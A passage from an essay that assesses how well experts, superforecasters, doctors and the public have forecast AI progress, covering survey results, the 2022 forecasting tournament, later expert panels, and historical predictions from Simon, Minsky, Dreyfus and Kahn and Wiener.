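| Win at StarCraft | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2022 | No |
| Write a high-school essay that earns high marks | 2023 | No |
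| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | Yes |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Yes |

Levermore judged the essay a few months before the researchers' date, and it is hard to believe anyone would still answer "no" today.

The researchers gave eight tasks at least an even chance, and the four that AI had not achieved were three video games and folding laundry. The six tasks that AI had achieved despite a nominal 10% chance all involved language, sound, pictures or code. A medical school that relied on these forecasts in 2016 would have expected software that could write notes too late, and a robot that could handle bed linen too early.

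The researchers' ten-year forecasts also look too cautious. They gave 15 of the tasks an even chance of being achieved by 2026, so if their forecasts were well calibrated, AI should have achieved seven or eight by now. It had already achieved six by February 2023. If it has achieved at least two of the other nine since then, the researchers' dates were too late on average.

Their forecast for mathematics was probably much too late. They gave software an even chance of winning the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, by 2051. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The contests differ, but not enough to make a 26-year gap plausible.

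Levermore lists several reasons for caution. Laboratories may have done some of the tasks without announcing it, and many verdicts were judgement calls, so he puts the true number of successes between 7 and 15. The survey's wording also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which software would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away, but when it asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, the median was 27.5%. Levermore scored only the first kind of question, and the researchers might have looked more cautious on the second.

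The larger problem is that nobody else answered the same 32 questions. A panel of GPs might have done just as well, so we can't tell from the score whether training in machine learning helped.

### AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues compared specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts about threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the specialists typically worked in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then in mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers were due in 2024 and 2030.

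By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four results in AI. The first group, "domain experts", were experts on the subject of the question, so for these four they were the closest the tournament had to AI specialists.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
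|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, but the AI experts did so by less. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, their answers about the Olympiad were almost equally bad, with Brier scores of 0.84 for the AI experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. But the difference could matter to someone who has to prepare for unlikely events. A government that planned for anything with at least a 5% chance would have planned for Olympiad gold if it had asked the AI experts, but not if it had asked the superforecasters.

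The superforecasters' mistake seems to have come from their usual method of starting with similar past cases. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote in an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could see why, since people who followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of exaggeration. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, after which it became much easier to see what had changed.

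### How much the AI experts knew about AI

McCluskey noticed nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants and may have missed those who had it. He thought he knew as much about the risks of AI as any of the experts he met. His impression was that the organisers had chosen experts for having a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk, and someone can publish on the dangers of AI without ever having trained a model.

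There were also very few AI experts. One of the tournament's questions was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly software that can do any intellectual work a person can. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median probabilities.

| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
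| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts, including those five | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

FRI quotes the 9% as the figure for "domain experts", which supports the view that the label means AI experts only. If about as many of them answered the benchmark questions, the best direct evidence that AI specialists forecast capability better than other people comes from a handful of people who may not have been specialists.

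The bottom row of the table is more relevant to doctors. It adds experts on nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, who, like doctors, know a great deal about a field other than AI. FRI's summary gives no separate accuracy scores for these people on the AI questions, so there is only indirect evidence about how well they did. Adding them lowered the 2030 figure from 9% to 3%, so they must have been more doubtful than the AI experts about the near future. It hardly changed the figures for 2050 and 2100, so the groups' longer-range views may have been similar.

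People from other fields may have done well on one question. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* combines experts of all kinds, and their median estimate of what developers were spending to train a leading AI system was $60 million, against $35 million from the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten reports a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. The evidence is weak because the leak may be wrong and the AI experts may have pulled up the combined estimate, but it doesn't support the idea that people from other fields are hopeless at such estimates.

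### Knowledge or optimism

The AI experts may have done better because they understood the technology, or simply because they expected more from it. The tournament's questions about climate technology help distinguish the two explanations, because progress there was slower than people expected.

| Outcome in 2024 | Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
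| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

On both climate questions, the experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters. If experts tend to expect their own field to advance quickly, they would make good forecasts about AI after 2022 and bad ones about hydrogen. That tendency would also fit AI Impacts' suggestion that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it. These two questions are a good reason not to credit the whole difference between the two groups to knowledge, though they can't prove that optimism explains all of it.

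The four AI results are also not independent tests. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised the scores on all three benchmarks and probably helped with the Olympiad. A group that happened to expect faster progress would have looked better on all four. The tournament's 2023 report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, found little or no difference between the two groups' forecasts for 2030 on the same three benchmarks. So the AI experts' advantage was mainly in predicting how soon the scores would rise.

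The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a small gap that could easily be due to chance. (A standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically vary.) Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the same as the bottom 3% of participants. Something the experts and superforecasters had in common seems to have mattered more than their differences. It may have been effort, since they spent months on the questions. If so, a doctor who spends ten minutes on a survey may forecast more like the public than like an expert.

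Individual experts and superforecasters were less accurate than the two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". FRI explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or about things that change slowly. Both kinds of question favour the baselines, but AI benchmarks are neither, and a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for them. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, though the median still did not beat "the trend continues". A planner would therefore have gained much more by combining many people's forecasts than by finding the right kind of expert.

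### A panel on which profession makes little difference

FRI has since set up a much bigger panel, which answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results, and FRI also summarised them in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI also asked 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

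On the whole, the computer scientists did not disagree with the economists, which suggests that training in machine learning does little to change what people expect. FRI compared the professions in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The panel's experts disagreed a great deal, but as individuals, so knowing that a forecaster is a computer scientist reveals little about her forecast. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

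An economist who agrees to answer questions about AI every month probably follows the subject much more closely than most economists do. Nobody has shown that the same is true of doctors, so we shouldn't assume that every professional can stand in for an AI specialist. Groups that agree can also all be wrong. Murphy and colleagues note that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying. Many of those executives have technical training too.

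The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters were usually close to the experts, but when they differed, they mostly expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030. The public's figure was 12% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

Most of the panel's questions have years to run, but three forecasts about capability already look too low or nearly so.

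In the summer of 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would "saturate" FrontierMath by the end of 2030, meaning it would score too well for the benchmark to remain informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, more than four years before the deadline. Unless that result turns out to be flawed, about three-quarters of the experts and nearly all of the public were wrong. The experts were less wrong than the public, as in the tournament, but they included economists and policy staff, so we can't attribute the difference to training in machine learning.

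The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI had already solved. The forecast was still badly wrong, because the score expected by the end of 2030 was reached within weeks, but the 33% exaggerates how suddenly the models improved.

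The third forecast is about METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Even chance of 8 hours by |
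|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The best model when the survey opened reached 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That figure was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left. It is too early to call the experts' forecast wrong, but that forecast leaves very little room for further progress in 2026.

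The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts here, which reverses the usual order. Their views had also changed more. In both 2025 and 2026, FRI asked the panel to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The superforecasters seem to have closed much of the gap with the experts without becoming computer scientists. By 2026 the two groups also had similar views of AGI. Both thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

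FRI plans to compare the accuracy of the professions as more questions resolve. That will be a much better test than the 2022 tournament, because it will include dozens of computer scientists instead of about five AI experts.

### One year ahead

People who follow AI closely can forecast benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, asked its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 answered. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. The respondents were not typical of AI specialists. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030.

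| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was closer to the actual score than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks, though only slightly on SWE-Bench Verified. Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right. On Cybench the forecasters were 20 points too low, apparently because some of them did not extend the existing trend and many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

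They did worse on questions that weren't about test scores. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, at the high end of the growth forecasters expected, gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue measures adoption more than capability, and knowing how models work gives little insight into how many companies will pay for them.

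The forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the low forecast for weapons resembles the biologists' mistake about virology. Many respondents did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help.

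Strong views about where AI was heading did not help much either, since people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the year's progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. The survey also had no comparison group of doctors or economists, and the median forecast of 421 people is usually more accurate than most of their individual forecasts. The survey therefore shows that a large group of people who follow AI can forecast test scores a year ahead, but not that an individual AI specialist can.

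### What training adds, and how far ahead

A trained person who has had feedback can forecast well a year ahead. In July 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast the best scores on MATH and MMLU by the end of June 2023. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th, where the 50th would be the middle. In the same year the tournament's participants were underestimating progress on both benchmarks, though their forecasts covered a longer period.

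His training was probably not the only reason his forecasts were good. He had been tracking forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that among these, both AI experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH. Other AI experts had similar training, but he had also compared forecasts with results. Two good forecasts by one person could be luck, but they fit Kahneman and Klein's point about feedback.

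Some of what a specialist knows is also easy to pass on, including what software can already do, which Gowers and the biologists had misjudged. A doctor who sees a benchmark's scores for the past two years before she answers has most of what she needs to extend the trend, and extending the trend was the one rule that even the tournament's combined forecasts couldn't beat. It is harder to pass on a sense of which methods are about to work, or which benchmark is nearly exhausted. Training in machine learning ought to help most with those judgments, but no one appears to have tested doctors and AI specialists on the same questions with the same background figures.

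The evidence that knowledge of machine learning helps is much weaker for forecasts five to ten years ahead. Researchers surveyed in 2016 judged the overall pace well over about six years, but they could not reliably say which tasks would come first, which is what a medical school most needs to know when it divides up its students' time. Their ten-year forecasts seem to have been too late, but nobody asked other people the same questions, so we don't know whether untrained forecasters would have been later still.

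There is no good evidence that training in machine learning helps with a forecast about 2046. The best-known comparison of experts' and amateurs' long-range predictions about AI, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is no longer valid. Choosing the specialist with the best short-term record may not help either. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about risks up to 2100.

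The missing comparison between doctors and machine-learning specialists would be easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If the organisers also invited a few hundred doctors, they could find out within two years how much accuracy doctors lose by not knowing machine learning, at least on forecasts that short. Until then, a planner has reason to give an AI specialist's forecast more weight than a doctor's on how software will score on tests next year, but only a little more on what it will do in 2031.

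## How forecasts made decades ahead have turned out

People have been forecasting AI twenty or more years ahead since the 1950s, and many of their target dates have passed, so those forecasts can now be checked. The most famous ones came from AI specialists and were decades too early. They are also the ones people most enjoy quoting, so they may give a distorted picture of what experts believed at the time.

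### AI specialists from 1957 to 1972

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

Herbert Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser tracked down the originals of many early forecasts and thinks this one sounds wilder out of context. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as working in rough physical surroundings or serving others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had in mind anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

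This defence seems too generous. Comparative advantage determines who does which job, and people can keep some jobs even if machines can do all of them. As a forecast of capability, Simon's claim had failed by 1980, or by 1985 on the usual dating. His view of which jobs would be automated last looks much better, since AI learned to transcribe speech and write code before it could fold laundry as well as a person.

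None of the main dated forecasts from this period, shown in the table, came true on time. Several were by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any human work | 1980 |
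| Good | 1962 | Machines can tackle the hardest problems in science | 1978 |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so roughly the 1990s |
| Good | 1970 | A machine far more intelligent than any person | 1994, give or take ten years |

Good deserves some credit for giving ranges, which few of his contemporaries did. He also learned from experience, postponing his date by 16 years between 1962 and 1970, but even the latest year in his last range was too early.

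Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may never have made the forecast he is best known for. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at once and later called the quotation made up. Errors in the article give good reason to believe him. Its author misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot hurrying between offices when, according to one of the researchers, nobody had demonstrated anything for him. Minsky's 1967 forecast is a fairer test because it is in his own published words. In 1961 he also said that machines "may" surpass people within his lifetime. That hadn't happened when he died in 2016, but he had said only that it was possible, so the outcome doesn't prove him wrong.

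Other specialists were more careful. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to think together for 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In 1977 John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, estimated that the breakthroughs AI still needed would take five to 500 years. These ranges were honest about the uncertainty, but too wide for a medical school to plan around.

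Most early AI researchers published no forecast of this kind. Those who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

A 1972 poll, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, gives a better idea of what ordinary specialists thought. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a version of Michie's own table, with figures labelled as percentages. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people, which would give almost the same split.

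Grace (2015) argued in *Michie and overoptimism* that these scientists didn't seem especially optimistic, because almost three-quarters of their forecasts had not yet failed. The fifty years ran out in 2022 without a machine that matched an adult human, so the people who chose 20 to 50 years were also wrong, and the 42% who said more than 50 years were right. The median answer was between 20 and 50 years, so the typical specialist was too optimistic, but much less so than Simon.

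One old poll is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* found almost no information about how the respondents were chosen or whether Michie ran the poll himself. Nobody asked the scientists how confident they were, so we can't calculate a Brier score for their forecasts.

There are few later forecasts to draw on. By the mid-1970s most researchers had seen that methods that worked on simplified problems failed on larger ones, and they became wary of giving dates. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser studied contains only three individual forecasts of HLMI published between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on when computers would match the estimated processing power of the human brain. The record of AI specialists at horizons of twenty years or more therefore consists mainly of forecasts by a few confident founders of the field and one poll.

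### The sceptics

The best-known early sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Researchers at the time were mostly trying to produce intelligence by writing explicit rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus argued that human skill depends largely on unconscious processes that nobody can turn into such rules. A GP who says diagnosis takes a sixth sense is making much the same argument.

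Histories of AI disagree about Dreyfus. Some say that he was badly informed and that researchers were right to ignore him. Muehlhauser expected to agree, but after reading the 1965 report he decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he can't know how the report would have struck him in 1965. He lists Armstrong and Sotala, who have studied AI forecasts in detail, among others who think Dreyfus was right on many points. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus's critique as one of five case studies, and concludes from them that experts are generally overconfident.

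Dreyfus claimed too much. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one following the kind of rules that researchers were then writing. As a prediction that rule-writing would disappoint, his argument held up for decades. But LLMs, which also run on digital computers, learn from examples instead of following such rules, and the title of his book, taken literally, is now wrong about translation, conversation and diagnosis from written records.

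Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, raised similar doubts at a panel discussion in 1961, but he didn't rule anything out. He said that pattern recognition and judgment were unusually difficult for computers, and he suspected that they would need a different type of machine, in which no single component had an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network, the kind of system behind today's LLMs, which stores what it has learned across a vast number of connections.

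In 1963 Shannon wrote that research on simulated nerve cells had a long-range future, but that he didn't expect anything spectacular from it for a decade or two. Funding for it dwindled to almost nothing after 1969, and the spectacular results came much later. He was right that the research had a future and that results would be slow to come, which makes his forecast one of the best from the period. But this example was picked with hindsight, and a planner in 1963 had no obvious reason to trust Shannon over Simon.

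### Doctors who expected too much

The GPs surveyed in 2018 were mostly doubtful about software, but doctors have also made the opposite mistake of expecting too much from it. In *Medicine and the Computer*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1970, the American physician William Schwartz expected computers to extend doctors' intellectual powers, and in some cases largely replace them, by 2000. In 1987 he and two computer scientists acknowledged in the same journal that few if any programs were actively advising doctors. By 2000 hospitals relied on computers for records and test results, but doctors still made diagnoses largely without them.

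The software that advised clinicians in the Kenyan trial was close to what Schwartz had forecast, but it came about 25 years after his deadline. Simon's forecast about chess was late by roughly as much, even though his expertise was in AI and Schwartz's was in medicine.

The psychiatrist Jerrold Maxmen went further in *The Post-Physician Era* (1976). He expected computers, working with health workers less trained than doctors, to make doctors obsolete in the twenty-first century. There is no sign yet of doctors losing their jobs this way, and health services still complain of having too few of them, but the forecast has more than seventy years left to run. The Kenyan clinical officers with an LLM are somewhat like the arrangement he described, but they were already doing much the same work without it.

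Schwartz and Maxmen were enthusiasts who chose to write about computers, so we can't infer from them what the average doctor of the 1970s expected. Their forecasts do show that medical training doesn't always make people sceptical about software, so a planner can't correct for professional pride just by moving every doctor's date earlier.

Cautious forecasts about medical software have sometimes held for decades. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 Fortune article about supporters of these systems, who imagined a program that would pool the knowledge of many medical specialists and diagnose better than any doctor. The journalist called this a fantasy, almost certainly "years and years away". It took about forty years for an AI system to beat experienced doctors even on written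 emergency records.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Individual examples can support almost any view of long-range forecasting, so it is better to score a whole list of forecasts written down in advance. The most famous list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became a professional futurist, and Anthony Wiener. It named 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

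In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from a range of scientific fields to independently rate every forecast on the list from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" items, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If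 those items were less likely, Kahn and Wiener must have given the first hundred more than 83%.

On that reading, the forecasters were far too confident. Someone who gives 90% to each of 100 forecasts and is right about 45 of them gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser compares the forecasters with untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

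Computing and communications supplied some of the book's best forecasts. The four that the judges rated highest were:

- cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide
- pervasive business use of computers
- direct broadcasts from satellites to homes
- many different applications for lasers

The four lowest-rated forecasts were all about subjects other than computing. Two were about human hibernation, one about using nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and power generation, and one about cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

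The successful computing forecasts were about adoption. Businesses already had computers in 1967, and futurists predicted that many more businesses would use them. Assuming that the trend would continue would have worked well. Simon and Minsky were forecasting a capability that no machine had, so they had no trend to extend. The computing successes are therefore not evidence that futurists can forecast AI.

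The 45% figure is also uncertain, because the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed least about the vaguest ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. We also can't tell how many of the hits were obvious, because nobody in 1967 asked other educated people to forecast the same innovations. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict the future, though Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in the book that are hard to read as anything but predictions.

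### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser later looked for large collections of forecasts that had been scored at least ten years after they were made. He found a few, commissioned another, and concluded that he could learn little from them, partly because the forecasts were vaguely worded and lacked a baseline for comparison. Both problems are severe in AI forecasts.

The research institute RAND ran one of the first large Delphi surveys in 1964. Forecasts from that year can be hard to score because their wording is vague. One, quoted by Muehlhauser, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a program that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. The forecast came true in 1997 if beating the world chess champion is enough, but it failed if the machine needed the general intelligence of a person with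 a high IQ.

A precise forecast can also become hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 or over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts about AI benchmarks can become hard to check much sooner. Anyone who forecast a FrontierMath score in 2025 now has to decide whether a score on the corrected problems counts.

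Most long-range forecasters didn't say how sure they were, so we can learn little about their calibration even when we know their hit rate. They also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the people who produced the most prominent long-range studies nor the organisations that paid for them ever went back to check the forecasts. Forecasters competing for prizes in a tournament may do better than those who expect nobody to check. When one method seems to have worked better than another, we can rarely tell why, because the studies didn't assign forecasters to methods at random.

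These problems limit the case against long-range forecasting as well as the case for it. Muehlhauser concluded only that past exercises can't show how good such forecasts are. His organisation, which gives grants to charitable causes, decided to keep making them with explicit probabilities so that it would eventually have its own record. A medical school could do the same at almost no cost, though most of its current staff would have retired before they could learn much about the accuracy of forecasts for the 2040s.

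### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

People who distrust AI forecasts often say that human-level AI has always been twenty years away. The main evidence for this comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which draws on a database of 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range.

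Armstrong and Sotala then split the forecasts into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. The two groups looked almost identical. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of the expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed looked similar too. They concluded that experts added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive, and many people have since repeated this conclusion.

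The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached a forecast, and exactly 62 forecasts were marked "expert authority". That label apparently covered both experts who trusted their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. Experts who gave reasons or used a model were therefore counted as "non-experts". Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake.

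Armstrong's recount, included in Grace's post, groups the forecasters by the work they do. It is the source of the first two columns of figures below. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a version of the data with duplicates and some unsuitable entries removed. "AGI researchers" are people who work directly on building human-level AI.

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead | Median date in forecasts since 2000 |
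|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

After the correction, AGI researchers and futurists give early dates, other AI researchers give later ones, and everyone else gives much later ones still. The samples are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000, so the exact dates mean little. The correction shows that AI specialists forecast differently from other people, but we can't say which group is closer to the truth, because none of the dates has been proved right.

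The cluster is still there, but it is weaker. Armstrong still sees a tendency in every group except "others" to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but among ordinary AI researchers only about a quarter of forecasts are in that range, barely more than the share putting AI over 75 years away. One explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes the forecaster's work sound important without the risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Another is that people who expect AI in a century don't bother to announce it. AI Impacts found some support for the second explanation, since survey answers were roughly a decade later than public statements from similar people.

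The cluster may also reflect who was in the database. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a cleaned version of the database came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The institute that paid for the database had links to the last two groups. A search of machine-learning conferences might have found a different pattern.

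The resemblance between recent forecasts and failed ones is weak evidence that the recent ones will fail too. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast with an earlier date had failed, and a forecast for 2100 could not have failed yet, however poorly founded it was. The failed forecasts were therefore bound to have fairly short horizons.

Two other results don't depend on the error. Forecasters often disagreed by fifty years, so most of them must be badly wrong whatever happens. They also did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them from dying, contrary to a popular theory. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala could test had a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In the cleaned data, the forecaster's age had almost no correlation with the predicted number of years until AI.

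In the cleaned data, the founders of the field appear to have been unusually optimistic. The median forecast in the whole collection put AI 30 years away, and all six forecasts made before 1980 were shorter than that, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But forecasts made before and after 2000 have similar horizons overall, so there is some truth in the joke that AI is always the same distance away, at least for people who make public statements.

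### How the date for HLMI has moved

Surveys avoid some of the problems with public statements because researchers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers about HLMI four times. It told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to think about feasibility, not adoption, so their answers are forecasts of capability. The dates for an even chance of HLMI come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

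| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

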